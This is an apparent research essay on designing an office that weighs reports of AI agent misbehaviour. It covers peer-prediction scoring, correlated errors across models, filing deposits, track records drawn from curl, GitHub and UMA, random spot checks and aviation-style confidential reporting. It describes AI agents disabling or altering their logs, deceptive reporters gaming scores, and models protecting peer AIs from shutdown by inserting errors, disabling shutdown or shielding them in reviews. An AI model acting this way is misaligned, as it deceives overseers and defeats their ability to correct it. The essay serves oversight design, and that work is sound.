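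The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Deciding whether an agent deliberately disabled its logging is probably more like interpreting a text than solving an equation.

The method can also fail when many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. Results were better with a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, but mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

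### Paying three models to grade a fourth

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies Kong's determinant score to AI models. One model answers questions, and three others grade each answer as correct or incorrect. The software scores the graders against one another on batches of eight questions, then adjusts each grader's probabilities towards the grades that score higher, without retraining any of the models. After ten rounds, it takes a majority vote of the graders.

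| Test | Best other method | Best grader alone, before the game | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The first three tests show real improvements, though they are smaller when compared with the best grader alone. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would be expected to score 25%, and every result on that test is below that.

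Kong's guarantee of honesty also applies to the graders. Chen and colleagues also prove that the graders' average reward approaches that of the best fixed strategy, and that the graders converge to honest reporting. In their analysis of learning, they assume that the graders start close to honest reporting and stay close after each adjustment.

"Honest" here means reporting one's own judgement, even if it is wrong. One grader's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 57% to 86%, almost exactly the level the other two reached. Such a large change is hard to explain if the grader was already reporting its own judgement. The graders seem to have learned to report what their peers would say, which helps only when the peers are right.

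The proof also assumes that the graders' errors are independent once the correct answer is known. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that the graders run separately, but models that run separately can still make the same mistakes. Two of the three graders belong to the Qwen family, and one of those is the model that wrote the answers.

### Asking whether two reports share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask an AI overseer whether two responses seem to be about the same source, instead of which response is better. Some pairs really do share a source, and others combine responses to different sources. The score is

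share of real pairs recognised + share of mismatched pairs rejected − 1

If the overseer recognises 80% of real pairs and rejects 90% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.7. Guessing gives zero.

The measure is designed to resist gaming. Rewriting a response can't add information about the source that the writer didn't have, so vague or invented responses should score lower. Robertson and Koyejo also prove a limit on how much shared information anyone can certify from *N* pairs without knowing how the responses are distributed. For Shannon's mutual information, the limit rises only with the logarithm of *N*, so each extra bit requires about 41% more pairs. Their measure can't exceed 1, and its limit is very close to 1 even for small samples. This favors their measure, but an overseer may still estimate it poorly.

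They tested it on ten datasets of translations, summaries and scientific peer reviews. The responses came from about 30 prompted behaviours per dataset, some faithful and others lazy or manipulative. The measure clearly separated the good behaviours from the bad in all ten datasets. When asked which response was better, the same AI model separated them in only four datasets without the source text and in nine with it. Without the source text, it gave invented "conspiracy theory" summaries of news stories an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.12 for summaries written by people.

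The researchers then tried to disrupt the scores by changing letter case, adding padding or inserting repeated patterns. On summaries of Reddit posts, a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair with one bad response 71% to 76% of the time, compared with 77% before the attacks. For a judge with the source text, the figures were 54% to 67%. But the attacks raised the measure's raw scores slightly. Robertson and Koyejo did not test an agent that fills its response with details just to overlap with other responses.

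The question "same source?" has a more basic problem in a dispute about misbehaviour, because reports that disagree can both score well. In the logging case, the engineer's and the developer's reports disagree about the only thing the judges need to decide, but both mention the same server, morning and forty-minute gap. The overseer should therefore conclude that they describe the same event, and both reports would score well.

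### From correct answers to misbehaviour

These three projects used exam questions, translations, summaries and reviews. None tested reports on what an AI agent had done. Peer review is perhaps the closest to an incident report, because the reviewer judges the source instead of restating it. It was also the hardest task for Robertson and Koyejo's measure, which ranked the faithful pair higher only 54% of the time.

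The liars in these experiments were also unusually easy to study, because in most of Qiu and colleagues' tests the deceptive model had instructions to lie about every question, so the expert could learn its habits from three examples. Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model that had learned during ordinary training to mislead people. But a reporter that is honest about a thousand minor faults and lies about one act of sabotage would be much harder to catch. The experiments show that peer comparison can improve answers and expose habitual liars, but they do not yet show that it can expose an occasional lie about a serious incident.

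### How often models make the same mistake

If two models accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to separate coincidence from shared error. If two models each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both accept a false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the rate rises to 8.8%.

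Measured correlations are often higher than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

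*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

A majority vote can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of its questions correctly, while the best of them answered 90.5% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

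Choosing models from different developers is a limited remedy for shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models, using two methods to read each one's judgement from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly. In the earlier example, lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces shared errors from 8.8% to 7.2%, whereas halving each model's error rate reduces them to 3.7%.

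Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open models to six leading ones, which doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but using only GPT, Claude and Grok gave 93.3%.

### What shared errors do to the score

Peer prediction can reward models for making the same mistakes. Suppose the two observers from the earlier example are copies of one model and always give the same answer. Each is as accurate as before, and neither lies. Their average scores nevertheless rise sharply:

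| Scoring rule | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.088 | 0.282 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.040 | 0.456 |

Kong's determinant score would be about ten times as high for the copies as for independent observers, so an office that ranked its reporters by this score would put the copies at the top. The office should therefore never score a model against a copy of itself, and should be suspicious of very high scores between related models.

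### Errors that all models share

If every model makes the same error, comparing their ratings can't reveal it. Suppose three models rate the severity of an incident as 2, 3 and 4 out of ten. The true severity may be 3, or it may be 8 if the agent altered its log in a way that lowered every model's rating by five points. The ratings are the same in both cases, so any score calculated from them is the same too.

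Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for any error common to all the judges. Finding such an error requires evidence from outside the group. If the outside check is noisy, its errors look exactly like errors that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two outside checks that fail for different reasons, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

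Models sometimes reveal a shared error by contradicting themselves. An office could ask each model separately whether "the agent disabled its logging" and "the agent did not disable its logging" are true. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three of the datasets that Gorbett and colleagues studied, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but contradictions proved only 2% to 11% of those claims false. When both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so this check can't detect the error.

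### Errors that only some models share

An error that only some models share causes disagreement, which peer prediction can use. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the lone specialist loses points by reporting hidden sabotage. Suppose a share *g* of the specialist's possible partners can also recognise it 80% of the time, while the rest say "bad" only at their usual false-alarm rate of 10%. Reporting the sabotage then pays if

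0.8*g* + 0.1(1 − *g*) > 0.17

which means that *g* must exceed 10%. Honest specialists can therefore earn more by speaking up even when almost 90% of the models miss the sabotage. A majority vote would still usually clear the agent, so the office has to look at who disagreed and why.

Average correlation is a poor guide to this kind of error. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. They suggest giving less weight to agreement between judges who tend to be wrong together if most judges share their errors, and counting a verdict's support outside the group if only a small group shares them. An office needs some cases with known answers to tell which situation it is in. But when Hossain and colleagues used such cases to choose a voting method for eight fact-checking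 datasets, a plain majority vote did best every time, so corrections may often be unnecessary.

### Models that protect one another

Models may also agree because they are protecting another AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told the models about past interactions with another AI but never told them to protect it. All eight sometimes acted to protect it from shutdown, for instance by deliberately putting errors in their responses or disabling the shutdown process. Some rates of this behaviour reached 99%, though that figure isn't specific to false reports. The behaviour was stronger when the other AI had been cooperative, and *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, found the same effect.

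Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) points out that when a company uses one AI to supervise another, the supervisor may give an inaccurate review if it thinks a negative one could get the other AI shut down. Competing agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments did the opposite and made false accusations, so an office can't assume that AI reporters are biased in one direction.

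A model could shield other AIs by reporting honestly on ordinary faults and reporting "fine" only when a bad verdict might shut another AI down. Such cases are rare, so the usual rate of "bad" reports would hardly change. If all the other models did this, an honest one would lose 0.17 points by reporting the misbehaviour, while each shielding model would gain 0.17 when paired with another shielding model. Reporting it would benefit the honest model only if more than 21% of its possible partners were also honest, about twice the share needed when the other models are honest but can't detect the sabotage.

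Selective shielding also violates the assumption behind Kong's score and Peer Elicitation Games that each reporter uses the same strategy on every case. An office could give reporters less reason to protect an AI by hiding which AI is under review and what will happen after a bad verdict. But a capable model may be able to work out both from the logs.

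## Combining deposits, track records and spot checks

An office can use different methods at different stages. At triage, it needs to know only how much a report changes the probability that an AI misbehaved. It can then compare the harm it expects an investigation to prevent with the cost of investigating.

Suppose 1% of the matters that reach the office involve real misbehaviour, so the odds are 1 to 99. A newcomer files a report with a plausible log extract, which triples the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of 2.94%. An investigation costs $20,000. If the misbehaviour could cause $10 million of harm and an investigation would prevent all of it, the expected benefit is $294,000, so the office should investigate. If the harm is only $100,000, the expected benefit falls to $2,940, which doesn't justify the cost of investigating.

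The same sum gives the smallest harm that justifies an investigation:

| Report multiplies the odds by | Probability of misbehaviour | Smallest harm worth $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (it adds nothing) | 1% | $2,000,000 |
| 3 (the newcomer) | 2.9% | $680,000 |
| 9 (C, who is right 90% of the time) | 8.3% | $240,000 |
| 99 | 50% | $40,000 |

For harms above $2 million, the office should investigate even if the report adds no information, so a first-time witness to harm that large needs no standing. Records matter most for moderate harms. For example, the office would investigate a $300,000 loss if C reported it but not if the newcomer did. All the thresholds double if an investigation would prevent only half the harm. An office with too few investigators should start with the cases where it expects to prevent the most harm per dollar.

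The harm figure is the weak point, because anyone can claim that $10 million is at risk. Staff should estimate the harm themselves from what the AI had access to.

### What happened to curl

Security bug reporting has the same problem on a large scale. Outsiders report faults in software, and a small team decides which reports to believe. One such team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that the program has perhaps thirty billion installations.

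The project began paying for reports of security holes in April 2019 and eventually paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people submitted faults that AI models had invented. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). If one report in twenty is genuine, that is at least 30 person-hours per real vulnerability.

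Reputation didn't help much. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers the standing of people whose reports fail, but they could open a new account the following week. Stenberg also tried a form that asked reporters to declare their use of AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it.

The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, and curl moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The number of reports dropped substantially. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. By May, reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, but most of them were now good. The end of the bounty doesn't explain this improvement. When asked what had changed, someone using the name bagder, who appears to be Stenberg, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

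By October 2026, invented reports had practically disappeared, although all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*). Companies that still paid were having more trouble. Apple limited the number of open reports in August after a flood of unchecked AI findings (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). Google stopped accepting reports on its open-source products because of invalid AI submissions (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Rewards probably attract bad reports, but they can't be the whole explanation, because in curl's last year of paying, other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no meaningful increase.

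Most of curl's reports now describe real but trivial faults. In November, an Anthropic service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) classifies five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A track record that counted any real fault as a success would show 41 correct reports out of 45, even though only five were vulnerabilities. An office should therefore keep a separate record of how well each reporter judges severity.

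Since 26 October, curl has required people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public, where volunteers can help to assess them (Stenberg 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Only high- and critical-severity reports stay private. Stenberg isn't worried that someone will publish a serious flaw by mistake, because researchers almost never understate what they have found. That may be less true of AI incidents, since a developer reporting on its own model has a reason to understate them.

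### When a deposit deters the right people

AI has made reports cheap to write, but people still have to check them. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quoted a security vendor's example of a scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000, so each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to check.

A filing deposit moves some of this cost to the reporter. Suppose the reporter expects the office to uphold the report with probability *p*, earns a reward *R* if it does, and forfeits a deposit *D* if it does not. A reporter who cares only about the money files if

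*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

which means that *p* must exceed *D*/(*R* + *D*).

*Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, by the programmer Bram Cohen, suggests a deposit of about $100. The curl project paid roughly $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability, so a $100 deposit would have deterred anyone with less than an 8% chance of success. That would have stopped the average reporter in 2025, when less than 5% of reports were genuine, but not in earlier years. If the reward were $10,000, the same deposit would deter only people with less than a 1% chance.

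This assumes that reporters know how likely they are to be right. Stenberg thought that many people who reported problems invented by AI believed they were helping, and someone who is sure of being right will willingly post a $100 deposit.

Most people who report AI misbehaviour don't expect a reward. With no reward (*R* = 0), any deposit deters a reporter who is less than certain and has nothing else to gain. A witness who is 90% sure expects to lose $10 of a $100 deposit. A rival developer who would gain $100,000 from an adverse verdict would profit on average from filing, even with a 0.1% chance of success. The deposit therefore removes disinterested reporters and leaves those who stand to gain from the verdict. It also deters the poor most, because people who don't have the money can't file, however certain they are.

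Much depends on when reporters get the deposit back. HackenProof's *Report Submission Requirements* describes a working version of the scheme on a bug bounty platform. Some programmes charge a fee, which reporters get back if their report is valid or duplicates a valid one. But "valid" means the programme paid a bounty for it. If a programme paid only for confirmed vulnerabilities, the people who sent the 45 reports to curl would have forfeited 40 fees, 36 of them on reports of real bugs. In an AI case, a true report may fail because the log has a gap. Cohen would return the deposit to anyone who was at all earnest, even if mistaken. An office that did this would have to judge earnestness, but it would not fine people because evidence was missing.

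Whoever keeps the forfeited deposits also gains by rejecting reports. Cohen warns that swindlers could set up sham bounties, collect the fees and never pay. An AI developer that ran its own reporting channel would have a milder form of this incentive. A reader of Cohen's post suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity, which would remove the incentive.

Stenberg considered charging a fee but rejected it for now. Taking payments from many countries and handling refunds would be a burden for a volunteer project, and a fee would keep out some people who had found real problems. One reader proposed a compromise that seems better suited to AI incidents. Established reporters would pay nothing, and new accounts would pay a deposit only if they wanted to be eligible for a reward. A witness who didn't want a reward could then file for free, but so could a rival developer with its own motives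 for making an accusation.

### Requiring a record instead

In July 2026, GitHub (2026) started limiting reports to its own bounty programme by track record rather than by deposit. Reporters who fall short of HackerOne's quality threshold can file only a limited number of reports, and a newcomer gets up to four. This gives first-time reporters a chance while limiting how much staff time each can take up. However, someone who opens ten accounts can file up to forty reports, so the quota's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open an account.

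GitHub also pays proven reporters more. It admits someone to a private programme after one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings, and a critical finding there earns at least $30,000 instead of $10,000. The low-severity route would be risky for an AI reporting office, because a patient liar could easily find seven trivial faults.

### UMA's approved proposers

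UMA, the network whose token holders settle Polymarket's disputed bets, added a track-record requirement to a system based on money. Previously, anyone who posted a bond could propose the outcome of a Polymarket contract. In August 2025, UMA approved a change that limits this to a list of experienced proposers, as The Block reported in *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Anyone can still dispute a proposal, according to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025), and token holders still vote on the disputes that reach them.

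The first list had 40 addresses, which had made 96% of proposals in the previous three months. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* puts their accuracy at 99.7%, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. The excluded proposers therefore made 4% of the proposals but about two thirds of the mistakes. If proposers as accurate as those on the list had made those proposals instead, total mistakes would have fallen by about 65%.

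The actual result was close to that. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month after enforcement began on 5 September. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so a change in the mix of contracts could explain some of the drop. Still, it is unusually good evidence that a simple record requirement can work.

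The requirement has since become easier to meet. Applicants for the first list who didn't work for Polymarket or Risk Labs, the team behind UMA, needed at least 20 proposals in three months and an accuracy above 95%. According to UMA's *default proposer whitelist*, five proposals in six months are now enough, with the same accuracy. Someone with exactly five proposals must get all of them right. A proposer who is right 85.8% of the time, the average for those the first list excluded, would do so 46% of the time, but would get 20 out of 20 right only 5% of the time. By November 2025 the list had grown to 177 addresses.

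Newcomers can qualify by making proposals on contracts that Polymarket leaves open to everyone. UMA removes proposers who time their proposals by watching other people's pending ones, which makes it harder to earn a record by copying.

An office could borrow most of this, but two features don't carry over well. First, UMA has thousands of easy questions, such as who won a football match, so an active proposer can build up a record within months. Second, UMA counts a proposal as accurate if it matched UMA's own final answer, so if a few large holders decide a disputed vote wrongly, the error also goes into the proposers' records.

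UMA's *UMIP-189*, which created the list, requires both Polymarket and Risk Labs to approve changes to the software. According to Polymarket Guide, critics objected that people would now need permission to propose outcomes and that the list would shut out skilled proposers. If a similar list were used for AI incidents, an AI developer with a say over it could remove the critics it found most awkward, so someone other than AI developers would have to maintain it.

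### Checking a few cases at random

Deposits and entry requirements affect who files a report. An office also needs reviewers to work carefully on the cases it assigns them. Peer prediction is meant to encourage this without ground truth, but reviewers who all say "bad" whenever the log has an odd number of lines can outscore honest ones.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this weakness is general. They consider mechanisms that use only the observers' reports and need no advance knowledge of how the evidence is distributed. If observers can also observe something irrelevant with little effort, no such mechanism can guarantee that honest reporting is the equilibrium that pays them most.

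Their alternative is very simple. With a fixed probability, a trusted evaluator examines the case, and the office pays the observer for agreeing with the evaluator. In all other cases it pays the observer a flat amount. Honest work is worthwhile if

probability of a check × extra pay for honest work when checked > cost of the effort

In the peer prediction example, the agent misbehaves in 10% of sessions, and observers notice 80% of the misbehaviour and raise a false alarm in 10% of the other sessions. Reviewing a session properly costs an observer $10 of effort. In checked sessions, the office pays $1,000 per point for agreement with the truth, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. An honest observer averages 0.126 points, or $126, per checked session, while one who ignores the evidence averages nothing. The office therefore has to check only 10/126, or about 8%, of sessions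 to cover the observer's effort.

Now suppose the office replaces the flat payment with Dasgupta and Ghosh's peer prediction score, also at $1,000 per point. In unchecked sessions, observers who all follow the odd-lines rule earn 0.5 points each and honest ones earn 0.088. Honest observers do better only if the office checks more than 78% of sessions. Peer payments make the problem worse because, unlike a flat payment, they reward observers for doing what the others do, and the checks have to outweigh that reward.

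Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that every mechanism of this type they knew of needs at least as many checks as the flat payment. Their comparison leaves out methods that require detailed prior knowledge or an unlimited crowd, such as those of Miller and colleagues and of Prelec, and it predates Kong's determinant score. Gao and colleagues also report that a peer-grading system based on the flat payment worked well over three years in a large university class.

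The proofs assume that the trusted evaluator may make mistakes but is not biased, that observers care only about their average pay and use the same strategy on every case, and that the chance of a check does not depend on what the observer reports. They also assume that payments cost the office nothing, as with grades or points. This last assumption matters a great deal here because checking less often requires larger payments. If each check is a $20,000 investigation, checking 8% of sessions costs about $1,600 per session. Checking 1% costs $200 per session, but the office would have to pay about $7,900 per point, and observers could lose thousands of dollars over one honest mistake. A single investigation can score everyone who reviewed the same session, which spreads its cost.

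Spot checks at this price deter laziness, but they don't deter someone with a large conflict of interest. In the logging case, the fund would gain $480,000 from a wrong verdict. If the office checked 10% of cases and always found the truth, the fund would have to lose more than $4.3 million when caught to be deterred.

Random checks also take up investigators' time that could go to the reports ranked most serious. An office with 200 reports and 20 investigations a month could choose 16 cases by expected harm and draw the other four at random from the remaining 184. The random cases will usually be less important, but they are the only way to learn how many true reports the office dismisses. They also make reporters' track records fairer, because otherwise the office would resolve only the cases it already thought serious or likely true. Each of the 184 reports has only about a 2% chance of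 being checked, so the incentive is weak unless the payments are large. An occasional check of a session that nobody reported would show what all the reporters had missed.

### Records from cases nobody has resolved

Even then, nine out of ten reports remain unresolved, but surrogate scoring rules still use them to build a track record. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) describes how to score a forecast against an unreliable stand-in for the truth, such as another observer's report, and correct for the stand-in's errors.

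Let *e*₁ be the share of guilty AIs that the stand-in clears and *e*₀ the share of innocent AIs that it accuses. Let *S*₁ be the score the forecast would get if the AI had misbehaved, and *S*₀ the score if it had not. The corrected score is

((1 − *e*₀)*S*₁ − *e*₁*S*₀)/(1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁) if the stand-in says "bad"

((1 − *e*₁)*S*₀ − *e*₀*S*₁)/(1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁) if the stand-in says "fine"

In the logging case, the monitoring system gave a 70% probability that the agent had disabled its logging. Its Brier score would be 0.09 if that was true and 0.49 if it was not. Suppose the stand-in is an observer who misses 20% of guilty AIs and accuses 10% of innocent ones. The monitor then scores −0.02 if the observer says "bad" and 0.55 if the observer says "fine". If the agent is guilty, the observer says "bad" 80% of the time, and the average is

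0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547 = 0.09

which is exactly what the monitor would have scored against the truth. If the agent is innocent, the average is 0.49, which is also right. Any single score may be far off (−0.02 is better than a perfect forecast should get), so the method needs many cases.

To tell a reporter who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, an office needs about 33 resolved cases. If it instead compares the reporter with an independent observer who is right 80% of the time, it needs about 102 cases but doesn't have to resolve any of them. Someone who files one report a month would take eight and a half years to reach 102 cases. Reaching 33 resolved cases would take 27 years if the office resolved only a tenth of the reports.

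The office still has to know the observer's error rates. Liu and colleagues estimate them from the pattern of agreement among the reports, given enough observers and cases. The office can't tell from agreement alone whether a group is usually right or always reversed, so it must also know whether misbehaviour occurs in more or less than half of the cases. It surely occurs in less than half of a random sample of an AI's sessions, but whether that holds for the cases people report is not obvious.

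The method also assumes that the cases look similar before any reports come in, that each reporter uses the same strategy throughout, and that reporters' errors are independent once the truth is known. The errors of copies of one AI model are not independent, so the method would overrate the copies and give a bad record to a specialist who noticed sabotage that they all missed. Random spot checks would help, because the office could measure error rates on investigated cases instead of inferring them from agreement among reporters.

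Liu and colleagues found that their surrogate scores reflected forecasters' true accuracy better than other peer prediction methods did on 14 sets of human forecasts. Wang, Liu and Chen had proposed in 2019 that a group could use peer scores as a substitute track record to give its better forecasters more weight before any question was resolved. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project that forecast whether scientific findings would hold up when repeated, used surrogate scores for claims that nobody was going to test. The project could show little about whether the scores had found the best experts, because it had no ground truth for those claims. An office would also lack ground truth, so it is safer to use peer-scored records to decide whose reports to read first than to decide a verdict.

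### Aviation's reports without weights

People can report unsafe events to the US aviation system without putting up money or having a record of accuracy. Pilots and others send their reports to NASA, which removes the names and publishes what it learns. The regulator, the FAA, may not use the reports for enforcement. A person who broke a rule can also avoid the penalty by reporting the event within ten days, provided the violation was accidental and they had not been found in violation during the previous five years, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the reporter's name.

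This reverses the incentives of a deposit. Reporters gain protection by filing, whether or not anyone confirms the report, so they have no reason to stay silent when they are unsure. NASA doesn't need to weigh one reporter against another because it isn't deciding whom to punish. It can look for patterns across many reports, and one false report does little damage. Under the five-year condition, a reporter's past affects only whether they escape a penalty, not whether they are believed.

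The protection works best for people who know about their own mistakes. In the logging case, an engineer might have accidentally given the agent permission to stop the logging service. Nobody else may know, and a system of deposits and penalties gives the engineer a strong reason to keep quiet. But the waiver covers only the regulator's penalties. An employer could still dismiss the engineer, so an AI version would also need to protect against dismissal.

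In 2026, a coalition of more than 120 organisations proposed SAFE, a similar system for incidents involving AI agents. Companies would tell affected organisations immediately, file a confidential report within four business days and publish preliminary findings within 30 days. But the AI company TinyFish points out that SAFE has no independent body to hold the data and no immunity for those who report. The proposal leaves regulators and injured parties free to use their legal rights, so the records a company preserves for others to learn from could also be used against it in court. A company that expects this will probably report less candidly, and asking it for a deposit or checking its track record would not change that.
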